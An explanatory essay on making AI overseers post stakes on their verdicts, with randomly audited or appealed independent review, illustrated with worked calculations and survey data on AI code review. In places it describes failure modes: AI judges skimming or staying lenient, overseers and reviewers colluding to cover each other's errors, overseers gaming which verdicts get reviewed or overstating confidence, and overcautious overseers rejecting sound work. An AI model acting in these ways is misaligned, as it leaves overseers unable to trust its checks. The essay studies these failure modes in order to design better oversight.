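# Making AI overseers stake on their verdicts, with independent review

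## What it means for an overseer to stake on a verdict

Staking on verdicts is a proposed way to keep the overseers of AI systems careful. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI model, examines an AI system's work and gives a verdict, such as accept or reject. Before the verdict counts, the overseer puts up something of value, which it loses if an independent reviewer later judges the same work and reaches the opposite conclusion. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made the underlying argument in 1974, that people who enforce rules need incentives just as much as people who might break them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies that argument to AI models that check other AI models.

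### More work than people can check

Software shows the problem most clearly, because AI now writes so much of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Programming teams usually check code through pull requests, in which someone proposes a change and a colleague reads it before the team accepts it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI review tools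 sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Public records show the same shift, though less starkly than the headline numbers suggest. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub, the main site for shared code. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. People may have read some of the pull requests that have no record of human review. The results also depend heavily on which projects are counted. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and about 31% of the people's. But humans reviewed alone less often when the change came from an agent (8% of reviewed agent changes, compared with 25% of reviewed human ones). Their comments also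 differed, and about a quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool.

So the checking moves to cheaper judges, and it is unclear whether they reduce the workload or do the job well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and developers worried about relying on it too much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that single AI judges of code consistently leaned towards the favourable reading. A lenient judge is hard to spot from its output. If nobody rechecks accepted work, a judge that reads every line and one that skims can leave the same long list of approvals.

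Scalable oversight is the problem of how weaker or costlier judges can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, or far more numerous. Early work stressed the scarcity of human attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) focuses on less capable systems overseeing more capable ones, and warns that the techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term, a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and a check at the time of use that catches false or harmful outputs. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Others include amplification, where a person judges hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and self-critique,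 where a model looks for flaws in its own answers. All of these use AI in the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains Google DeepMind's view that human overseers alone will not suffice, because supervision gets harder as the gap in capability widens, and harder still at machine scale and speed.

Debate and related methods try to make it possible for the judge to reach a good verdict. A stake addresses whether the judge makes the effort to do so.

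### One round of the scheme

Suppose an AI agent submits a change to the password-reset code of a web service. The change passes the project's tests, but anyone already logged in to the account, including an intruder, stays logged in after the reset. A second AI model acts as overseer and gives a verdict, either accepting or rejecting the change. The company that runs the service pays the overseer's operator a fee of, say, $1 per verdict. For a careful review, the operator must pay for computing time to run the code and trace what it touches, while a quick skim costs almost nothing.

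When the verdict comes in, the company sets aside $20 of the operator's money as the stake. Most verdicts then stand, but some go to review, a second judgment of the same change by a reviewer who had no part in the first. Somebody who dislikes the verdict can appeal, which means asking for a review, usually for a fee. The company also runs random audits, in which it picks verdicts at random for review, whether or not anyone objects. In this example it picks one in ten, so the review rate is 10%. Random audits matter here because an appeal is unlikely. The overseer skimmed the change and accepted it, so the coding agent has no reason to complain, and the users whom the flaw endangers do not know about it.

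The reviewer tries a password reset, notices that the old session still works and rejects the change. This overturns the verdict, so the overseer's operator loses the $20. The operator would have got the money back if the reviewer had agreed with the overseer, or if the change had not been randomly selected for review. If the reviewer always caught the flaw, a wrong acceptance like this would cost the operator $2 on average, twice the fee. Real reviewers miss some flaws and sometimes overturn correct verdicts. An overturned verdict therefore means only that the reviewer disagreed, and the overseer can lose its stake even when it was right.

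The scheme has four parts: the stake, the selection of verdicts for review, the reviewer, and the settlement that returns or takes the stake. A weakness in any one can make the other three ineffective. If the overseer can predict which verdicts the company will select, it can save its effort for those. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the overseer, both will miss the password flaw and the settlement will reward the mistake. The stake also has little effect if the settlement comes months later or the operator can avoid it by opening a new account.

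A monetary stake affects an AI model only through its operator, who decides which model to run, how long it may work on each change and how to train it. During training, a developer can use reward instead of money, lowering the model's score when a review overturns its verdict. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, which doesn't require the model to reason consciously about rewards.

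### Penalties, extra judges and insurance

A developer could leave the overseer alone and penalise the coding agent for bad code. Developers do want that penalty, but it acts on a different party, and it can weaken the checking. Agarwal and colleagues show how in a simple game between a solver, which does the work, and an auditor, which decides whether to have it checked. Say a successful catch earns the auditor 10 points, a false alarm costs it 2, and every audit costs it 1 (the numbers are only illustrative). If a share q of the work is sound, an audit brings in

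10(1 − q) − 2q − 1 = 9 − 12q

points on average. Once more than 75% of the work is sound, the auditor does better by not auditing at all. Penalties that improve the solver's work thus eat away at the reason to check it.

The conflict is sharper at the game's balance point, where the audit rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward for a good verdict and its reward for a bad one. Doubling that difference halves the audit rate but leaves the share of sound work unchanged, because that share depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues add that the balance point is not generally stable, so models in training may never settle there, and the result is better read as a warning about the direction of the pressure than as a forecast. A stake changes the auditor's payoffs by penalizing it for errors it lets through, but this does not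 remove the difficulty altogether. As the work improves and errors become rarer, skipping a check leads to a penalty less often, so the stake or the review rate may have to rise.

Adding more judges is another common remedy. Anthropic runs a team of AI agents on nearly every pull request its staff open. The agents search for bugs in parallel, then check what they found to remove false alarms, and a person still decides whether to approve. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, though this doesn't measure how many bugs remain. Judges who merely score the same work and vote offer less. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sorts AI judging systems by how they check their claims, describes such votes as replicated verdicts that nobody has verified further. Judges lose nothing by being wrong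 in either arrangement. A larger panel can make each judge lazier, since each can count on the others to find the bug. Agarwal and colleagues list this kind of free-riding among the hazards of using several critics. The two remedies can be combined by having a panel stake on its verdict, as either the overseer or the reviewer.

Insurance also puts money behind a judgment, but its purpose is to compensate for harm. If the password flaw let an intruder empty a customer's account, an insurer would compensate whoever bore the loss and spread the cost over everyone who buys cover. An overseer loses its stake as soon as a reviewer overturns the verdict, even if no intruder ever exploited the flaw, and the stake may be far too small to compensate a victim. The loss has to stay with the overseer to encourage care, so an operator who could insure its stakes cheaply would have much less reason to run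 a careful overseer.

### How far the scheme exists

Parts of this approach are in use. On Kleros, a blockchain-based online arbitration service, jurors post deposits and can lose part of them when they vote against the final outcome. For AI overseers, the evidence so far comes from small training experiments. In one, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter solver and auditor together on programming problems.

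An appendix to the same paper comes closest to the whole scheme. An auditor flags or passes each answer, and a judge, either a human or a debate between AI systems, reviews every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The sample is drawn after the auditor has committed to its verdicts, and neither the solver nor the auditor can see the draw. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward. Agarwal and colleagues present this protocol as a proposal. Their experiment instead scored answers against known tests, which give a definite result that is unavailable for most work outside programming.

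No known public report describes an AI developer using the whole scheme. OpenAI's account of its own practice is the closest to the code-review example. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer reads every pull request inside the company, and that the reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer is meant to raise a problem only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking the claim plus the expected damage from a false alarm. This formula includes a penalty for wrong comments but none for missed bugs, beyond the forgone saving. The paper describes no stake that the reviewer loses when someone later overturns its verdict. It does warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

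A second OpenAI system, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate AI agent to approve or deny a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. It approves about 99% of them. In OpenAI's tests on prepared cases, this judge denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads). OpenAI also tracks how often users override the judge, and has people and AI systems try to fool it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar check done after the fact, estimating that the company's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. These checks measure a judge's average performance and can lead a developer to retrain or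 replace it, but neither company describes a loss that follows from a particular verdict.

Bodkin and colleagues go further and say that there is no documented case of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. This conflicts with Trębacz's talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which presents OpenAI's code review as scalable oversight in practice. The disagreement is mostly about the term, since Bodkin and colleagues mean research protocols such as debate. Their own proposal resembles staking but applies to people. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and asks the humans responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can. The humans risk losing permission to continue, and the audit tests their understanding, whereas a staking scheme would test a verdict.

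Even a complete version of the scheme could fail in three ways that a larger stake would not fix. A risk-averse overseer, which gives more weight to avoiding the $20 loss than to earning the $1 fee, may reject sound changes, refuse hard cases, or give whichever verdict a reviewer is least likely to overturn. An overconfident overseer that rates its skim as 99% reliable, when the true figure is 80%, will see little to gain from reading more closely. Finally, the overseer, the reviewer and perhaps the coding agent could collude to protect one another's mistakes. Copies of one model might do this without exchanging a message, and AI products already review much of their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed, and in 208,145 of them the product that wrote the code was also a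 reviewer.

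## What the overseer loses, and how large the loss must be

The $20 stake in the password-reset example was an arbitrary figure. Whether it is enough depends on how much effort careful judging takes and how often a review would catch an overseer that only skimmed. But the amount only matters if the loss falls on the person or system that decides how carefully to judge.

### What people, firms and models can lose

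A person or firm can stake money, and expecting to lose some of it after a bad verdict is a reason to judge carefully. Future work can also serve as a stake. A company might hold no deposit and instead stop sending cases to an overseer whose verdicts keep failing review. This is a loss only if the overseer profits from those cases. If it earns 10 cents a verdict after costs, losing the next 200 verdicts costs it as much as losing a $20 deposit. If the fee barely covers its costs, it loses little when the cases stop.

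A panel of judges can also reduce the voting weight of a member whose verdicts reviews keep contradicting. A human member may mind losing influence, or fees that depend on it. The reduction helps even if the member doesn't mind, because the panel's decisions depend less on its least reliable judge. This selection effect doesn't require an incentive, so it works as well with AI judges as with human ones.

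For an AI model in training, the stake is reward. A lower reward leads the training algorithm to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), which is how penalties work for Agarwal and colleagues. The penalty has to be large relative to the other rewards, including any deduction for effort. Its absolute size matters little, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best-scoring behaviour the same. A model loses no reward for reading carefully unless the developer deducts points for computing time.

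A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so a fine alone won't improve its reviews. If the company fines the operator $20 on Monday, the model will skim the same kind of change on Tuesday unless the operator has retrained it, replaced it or given it more computing time.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to rely on just telling a model in its prompt that it will lose points for a wrong verdict. However, most of them measured whether a model declines to answer rather than how hard it checks.

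*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned nothing. The prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked the model to maximise its expected score. With a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose.

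*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises other experiments, whose results are less uniform. In one, frontier models declined more often as the penalty grew, but not by the amounts that would have maximised their score. In another, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a confidence threshold of only 10%, which looks far too cautious. In a third, models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Models seem to struggle partly with combining the steps, because they chose better when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. An operator can handle the last step by asking the model for its confidence and applying the threshold outside the model. This improved results in the RiskEval experiment, even though the models' own abstention hardly responded to the stated penalty.

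*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring effort. It tested five models that are now well behind the frontier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a wide range of tasks with short prefixes added, some promising a $1,000 reward and others threatening a loss of money. The threatened loss consistently made answers longer, and for four of the five models it raised effort and quality more than the promised reward did. Across all the motivating prefixes, however, gains in quality were modest and varied by model. An AI judge also did the scoring, and a longer answer is not necessarily a more thorough check. Mentioning consequences can even make a judge less strict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges generally became more lenient when the prompt mentioned what low or high scores would mean for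 the model under judgment.

Penalties have a much stronger effect when they are part of training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with the same three outcomes. Raising the deduction for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised the share of questions the model declined from almost zero to 34%. On logic puzzles, a deduction of 20 points made an even smaller model decline every puzzle, so a penalty can also be too large.

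These results required training a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a mix of penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, its rate of declining changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. An operator with both high-stake and low-stake cases would probably do better to send the high-stake ones to a model trained under a heavy penalty than to use one model for all cases and tell it the stake in each.

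### The smallest stake that makes care pay

Suppose an overseer can judge a case carefully, at a cost of e, or carelessly, at no cost. Its verdict is right with probability p if it is careful and t if it is careless. The company reviews a verdict with probability ρ. A review overturns a wrong verdict with probability a and a right one with probability b. A careful overseer then loses its stake D with probability

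ρ[(1 − p)a + pb],

where the first term covers wrong verdicts that the reviewer catches and the second covers right verdicts that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. For a careless overseer, t replaces p. Subtracting one probability from the other gives ρ(a − b)(p − t), which is how much less often a careful overseer loses its stake. Care pays if the money this saves is at least the cost of the effort:

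D·ρ·(a − b)·(p − t) ≥ e.

Suppose careful judging costs $1 per verdict and the company reviews one verdict in ten. Careful verdicts are right 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, and the reviewer overturns 90% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones. A careful overseer then loses its stake on 1.8% of its verdicts and a careless one on 4.2%. Being careful saves an average of 2.4% of the stake per verdict, so the stake has to be at least $1/0.024, or about $41.70. The $20 stake in the password example would be too small at these accuracies, because it would only justify effort costing up to 48 cents per verdict.

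The overseer collects the fee f whether or not it was careful, so raising the fee doesn't make it more careful in a single round. But the fee determines whether a careful overseer will take the job. At the minimum stake, that overseer still loses 1.8% of $41.67, or 75 cents per verdict on average, and half of that loss comes from verdicts that were right. The fee must cover the 75 cents and the $1 of effort, so it must be at least $1.75.

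Changing one part of the example at a time shows what drives the cost (amounts in dollars per verdict):

| Case | Minimum stake | Careful overseer's average loss | Minimum fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 41.67 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Company reviews every verdict | 4.17 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Reviewer never errs (a = 1, b = 0) | 33.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Weaker reviewer (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) | 83.33 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
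| Mostly sound work (p = 0.99, t = 0.95) | 312.50 | 3.38 | 4.38 |

Reviewing every verdict instead of one in ten cuts the stake to a tenth, but the overseer's average loss stays the same because it loses the stake ten times as often. The company also pays ten times as much for reviews. A better reviewer lowers both the stake and the fee. If the reviewer overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often, then a equals b and no stake is large enough.

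The last row is the difficult case for AI oversight. When 95% of the work is sound, an overseer that accepts everything unread is right 95% of the time. Careful reading can raise its accuracy by only a few percentage points, so the stake has to be more than seven times as large. This quantifies the difficulty Agarwal and colleagues found in their game between solver and auditor, where better work weakened the auditor's reason to check it.

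All these figures are lower bounds for a rather idealised overseer. It estimates its own accuracy correctly, whereas an overconfident one would underestimate how much taking care improves its accuracy. It is risk-neutral, so it treats a rare large loss the same as a frequent small one with the same average. The reviewer is also as likely to catch its careless mistakes as the ones it makes despite taking care.

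An operator can learn little from one fine, because at the same percentages a careless model is fined only about 2.3 times as often as a careful one. After 100 verdicts, the operator would expect roughly two overturned verdicts from a careful model and four from a careless one, and chance could easily hide that difference. After 1,000, it would expect 18 and 42, and could replace the worse model with some confidence.

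### Becker and Stigler's bond

The classic proposal for a bond of this kind concerned police officers, auditors and other enforcers. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that an enforcer post a bond and forfeit it for misconduct. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the underlying model in a few lines. An officer can take a bribe B. With probability d the state finds out and dismisses the officer, who then earns ordinary pay elsewhere. Otherwise the officer keeps both the bribe and the job. Honesty pays if the officer's wage exceeds ordinary pay by at least

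B(1 − d)/d.

For a $1,000 bribe and a 10% chance of detection, the premium is $9,000. A premium that large would make the job much more lucrative than ordinary work, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging the officer the same amount to take it. The officer then earns no more than ordinary pay overall, but would lose $9,000 if caught taking a bribe.

In theory, the state could deter corruption with hardly any audits by raising the entry fee for the job as it cut the chance of detection towards zero. But Olken notes that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire officers without cause. Staking on verdicts also differs from this model, in which an honest officer never loses the bond. Even the best overseer will sometimes lose a stake, because honest people make mistakes and so do their reviewers.

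Field evidence on enforcers suggests that deterrence depends on the size of the loss and the chance of incurring it in combination, though neither study in Olken's lecture tested a bond. Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied a 1996 crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals, using the prices that purchasing officers paid for identical supplies. Higher pay for the officers was associated with lower prices only in the later phase, when monitoring was less intense. That fits the model, since heavy monitoring can deter everyone whatever their pay, and good pay gives an officer more to lose when monitoring is moderate. In Olken's own experiment in Indonesia, some villages learned that the government was certain to audit their road project, when the usual chance was 4%. The share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. The auditors mostly found missing receipts and skipped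 procedures, which rarely prove theft. So reviewing everything may achieve less than calculated if the reviewer cannot establish that something was wrong.

Ordinary employers rarely ask for bonds, and Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) tried to explain why in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. In their simplest model, a firm should demand a large bond and spend nothing on monitoring. Yet about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and firms inspected every expense claim to some degree when they could have checked a few and punished abuses severely. Workers' lack of cash didn't seem to explain why bonds were rare, because firms could still have taken whatever new workers were able to pay.

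Dickens and colleagues took three other obstacles more seriously, and each has a counterpart in AI oversight:

- **The holder's temptation.** An employer that holds a bond gains by accusing the worker of shirking. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't remove the problem, because the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to extract longer hours or lower pay. A company that holds an overseer's stake and also chooses the reviewer has the same kind of power over it.
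- **The courts.** American and English courts, as Dickens and colleagues described them, refused to enforce contract terms that set damages above the loss a breach had caused. A $41.67 forfeit for a wrong verdict that did no harm could look like such a penalty. Courts did not usually treat dismissal as one, which favours future work as the stake.
- **Morale.** Harsh penalties can offend the many workers who never shirked. Dickens and colleagues suspected that resistance of this sort limited bonds more than anything else. It would matter for human overseers, and for an operator deciding whether to take the contract, but not for a model.

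### When the overseer has too little to lose

An overseer can lose only what it has, a limit economists call limited liability. An operator with only $10 to stake on each verdict will respond to a nominal penalty of $41.67 as if it were $10. The company can make up for a small stake by reviewing more verdicts. In the example, a $10 stake is enough if the company reviews at least 42% of them.

Alternatively, the company could require no stake and instead pay the operator $41.67 whenever a reviewer upholds its verdict. The operator would have the same incentive to be careful, because the gap between the good and bad outcomes of a review is unchanged. But this would cost the company more, since reviewers uphold far more verdicts than they overturn. The company would pay out on 8.2% of a careful overseer's verdicts, or an average of $3.42 per verdict. With a stake, it pays a fee of $1.75 per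 verdict and recovers an average of 75 cents in forfeits, for a net cost of $1.

The number of verdicts that share a deposit also matters. If one $41.67 deposit covers 100 verdicts, the first successful review uses it up, and the operator has no deposit left to lose on the other 99. An operator that expects to lose the deposit anyway might as well skim all 100 cases.

For the same reason, the stake has to stay locked until no review can overturn the verdict. Otherwise, an operator might collect its fees, withdraw the stake and disappear before the reviewers report. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, also freezes jurors' deposits while a case is open, and sets the amount at risk by a formula tied to each court's minimum stake.

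Locking up a stake costs the operator more the longer it lasts. At 5% annual interest, locking $41.67 for a week costs about 4 cents. Locking it for a year costs $2.08, which is more than the whole fee. An operator that gives 10,000 verdicts a day and waits a week for each to become final would have about $2.9 million locked up at any time. The company can reduce this amount by drawing its audit sample soon after the verdicts are in and releasing the stakes on the other nine-tenths, if nobody can still appeal those verdicts.

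### Stakes that follow stated confidence

With a flat stake, the overseer loses the same amount for a wrong verdict whether it was sure or only 50% confident. The company could instead ask the overseer how confident it is and make the loss depend on the answer.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simple version for short factual questions. Each question comes with a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining earns nothing. A model with probability c of being right earns c − 0.85 on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is above 0.85. An overseer scored this way would pass its doubtful cases to someone else. The rule gives the model an incentive to decline when it is unsure, but can't ensure that it knows its own chance of being right.

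Getting an honest probability from the overseer is harder than getting an honest yes or no. Letting it bet in proportion to its stated confidence rewards exaggeration. Suppose it stakes $80 at even odds if it says 80%, and $100 if it says 100%. An overseer with an 80% chance of winning gains $48 on average by betting $80 and $60 by betting $100, so it should always claim to be certain.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a payment that is highest in expectation when the stated probability is the true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which charges the square of the distance between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose the most the overseer can lose on a reviewed verdict is $100, and it believes the reviewer will uphold the verdict with a probability of 80%:

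| Stated confidence | Loss if upheld | Loss if overturned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $16.00 | $36.00 | $20.00 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $64.00 | $16.00 |
| 99% | $0.01 | $98.01 | $19.61 |

Honesty is cheapest, and this holds for any belief. If the overseer believes c and states r, its average loss as a fraction of the maximum is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first part disappears when r equals c. The second part gives the overseer a reason to be careful, because it shrinks as the chance of being upheld rises from 50% towards 100%. In the earlier example, reviews uphold 82% of careful verdicts and 58% of careless ones. If the overseer states the matching figure with each verdict, the maximum loss must be about $104 to make care worthwhile. That is more than the flat stake of $41.67, but an overseer that honestly says 82% would lose about $70 if the reviewer disagreed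 and $3.38 if the reviewer agreed. The fee would have to rise to about $2.54, because the overseer would lose money on upheld verdicts too, but the company would learn which verdicts are less reliable.

If the company reviews low-confidence verdicts more often, the overseer can avoid some reviews by overstating its confidence, which would make its stated confidence less reliable. Dividing each loss by the probability of review removes this incentive, but it makes the losses on rarely reviewed verdicts very large.

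The stated number is also a forecast of the reviewer's decision rather than of the truth. With the reviewer in the example, an overseer that is 80% sure it is right should say 74%, because it has a 72% chance of being right and upheld, plus a 2% chance of being wrong and upheld. If the overseer and reviewer tend to miss the same errors, the overseer can be perfectly calibrated to the reviewer's decisions and still be wrong. Beren makes the same point in a speculative blog post about AI training, writing that such scores calibrate a model only to the behaviour of the other parts of the system.

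In Beren's proposal, AI verifiers state how likely a second-level verifier is to uphold their findings, and a model that thinks its task is impossible can appeal, stating its chance of success. Brier scores determine their rewards. The model can lose points by appealing but not by staying silent, so it might learn never to appeal. To prevent this, Beren proposes forcing an appeal at random moments and penalising the model if it gives a high probability of success to an appeal it had not made by itself. Overseers similarly need to stake on acceptances as well as rejections. If a company took stakes only on rejections, accepting would be the safe choice, and the overseer of the password change would have risked nothing by accepting it.

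## Which verdicts are reviewed

The minimum stake of $41.67 was based on reviewing one verdict in ten, whatever the overseer had decided. In practice, the rate depends on what triggers a review. The losing party can appeal, or the company can audit verdicts at random. A third party can also challenge a verdict by posting a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if the reviewer upholds the verdict.

| Trigger | Who pays | What picks out the verdict | Errors that escape |
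|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The losing party pays a fee, and the company covers the rest | The loser's knowledge of its own work | Errors in the judged party's favour, and errors not worth the fee |
| Random audit | The company | Chance | No particular kind, but a 10% audit misses nine errors in ten |
| Bonded challenge | The challenger if it loses, the overseer or the company if it wins | Whatever the challenger finds by looking | Errors that are hard to find or prove, or too rare to be worth looking for |

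### What the losing party knows

Random audits mostly confirm correct verdicts, because most verdicts are correct. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals avoid much of this waste. Losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong, so they tend to appeal the cases where an error is likely. Relying on appeals can be cheaper than making every first decision more accurate.

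According to Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), the parties sort themselves this way only if the total cost of an appeal lies between what the appeal is worth to a party that was wronged and what it is worth to one that wasn't. Suppose an accepted change is worth $10 to the coding agent's operator, and the reviewer overturns 90% of wrong rejections and 10% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $9 after a wrong rejection and $1 after a right one. If preparing an appeal costs 50 cents, the operator will appeal every rejection. A fee of more than 50 cents but less than $8.50 stops only the appeals against right rejections. If preparing an appeal cost $12, the company would have to subsidise it by between $3 and $11.

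A flat fee works less well when some changes are worth far more than others. If a change is worth $100, appealing a correct rejection is worth $10 on average, so a $5 fee won't prevent it. The company can do better by charging $20 and refunding it to anyone who wins. Appealing a correct rejection then loses the fee 90% of the time, at an average cost of $18, while appealing a wrong one loses it only 10% of the time. At these accuracies, for any change worth between about $3 and $185, a $20 refundable fee deters appeals against correct rejections without deterring appeals against wrong ones.

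Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that the sorting breaks down if appeal judges think about who appeals. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge can reverse every appealed decision without reading the case. But then every loser has a reason to appeal, and an appeal is no longer a sign of error. Shavell answered that court procedure should forbid this inference, and the civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that a judge who cited it would be acting improperly. Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would ignore useful information just because a rule required it. A company has a simpler remedy than a court because it can mix appealed verdicts with randomly audited ones and not tell the reviewer which are which.

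It is less clear that an AI agent knows when it was wronged. An overconfident agent will also appeal correct rejections. An agent may also find it easier to rewrite a change and resubmit it than to appeal, so some wrong rejections will never be discovered. Shavell (2010) describes a similar problem in the courts, where a party may gain little from a reversal that would benefit society by making new law.

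### The threat of an appeal

The option to appeal can also improve verdicts that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models an adjudicator who chooses a number, such as the damages one litigant must pay another, and whose preferred number differs from the correct one. Either litigant can appeal at a known cost. The appeals court always substitutes the correct number, and the adjudicator may also be penalized for being overturned.

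Suppose the correct award is $100 and an appeal costs each side $10. The plaintiff will appeal any award below $90, and the defendant any award above $110. An adjudicator who would like to award $60 awards $90, because the plaintiff would appeal anything lower and get $100. Nobody appeals, so the litigants pay nothing for the improvement from $60 to $90. The award is still $10 too low. Cheaper appeals would narrow that gap, and in this model a full subsidy would close it.

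The size of the penalty makes no difference here, because no one appeals and the adjudicator never incurs it. It matters when the adjudicator is unsure who will appeal. The adjudicator then takes some risks, some people appeal, and a larger penalty brings decisions closer to the correct one. This version is closer to staking, but Shavell's adjudicator always knows the correct answer and departs from it by choice. An overseer that skims doesn't know which of its verdicts are wrong, so it can't keep its errors just small enough to avoid an appeal.

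Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring, which deters a biased adjudicator only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from escaping a check. Random checks cost money even if every decision is correct, whereas the threat of an appeal can deter bias even if nobody appeals. Either system can be better, depending on the costs and on how far decisions stray from the correct ones.

Filtering appeals to save money can weaken the threat of appeal. In one of Shavell's examples, the correct decision is 10 and the adjudicator would prefer 2. The adjudicator chooses 8 when the court must hear every appeal, but 6.54 when the court can refuse appeals that cost more than they are worth.

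Appeals can make a conscientious decision-maker less careful. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models one who cares about getting the final outcome right and can rely on a higher court to correct mistakes. Suppose an uncorrected error bothers the decision-maker as much as losing $10, and appeals correct half of all errors. If the penalty for being overturned is $2, an error costs the decision-maker $6 on average, compared with $10 without appeals. Appeals raise the average above $10 only if the penalty exceeds $10. The full model also includes the effect of appeals on crime, which can strengthen or reverse this result.

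### Nobody appeals a mistaken acceptance

Shavell's basic model has a litigant on each side, but AI oversight often has only one. The coding agent may appeal a rejection, but nobody appeals a mistaken acceptance like the one in the password example. Shavell shows that when only one party can appeal, appeals don't restrain decisions in that party's favour. A stake makes this worse by giving the overseer a reason to prefer the verdict nobody will appeal.

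Suppose the overseer believes that a change is bad with probability x, and the reviewer never errs. Let ρᵣ be the probability that a wrong rejection goes to review, and ρₐ the same probability for a wrong acceptance. If the overseer rejects the change, it loses its stake D only when the change is good and a review follows, so its average loss is (1 − x)·ρᵣ·D. If it accepts, its average loss is x·ρₐ·D. Rejecting is cheaper when

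x > ρᵣ / (ρᵣ + ρₐ).

If half of wrong rejections and a tenth of wrong acceptances go to review, the threshold is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. With a $20 stake, an overseer that is 80% sure the password change is flawed would lose $2.00 on average by rejecting it and $1.60 by accepting it, so accepting is the better choice if only the stake matters.

A larger stake doesn't help, because D appears on both sides and cancels. If the company never reviews acceptances, the threshold is 100% and the overseer has no financial reason to reject anything. Reviewer errors can also raise the threshold. Suppose the coding agent appeals half of all rejections, whether right or wrong, and the company audits a tenth of all acceptances. If the reviewer overturns 90% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones, the overseer should reject only when it is more than 92% sure that the work is bad.

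Some AI judges are too lenient even without this incentive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI models' answers to a Polish legal examination and scored every one higher than the official committee had. It put only 5 points between the best and worst answers, while the committee put 29 between a strong answer and the weakest. This is one exam and an old model, but the judged party would never appeal errors of this kind.

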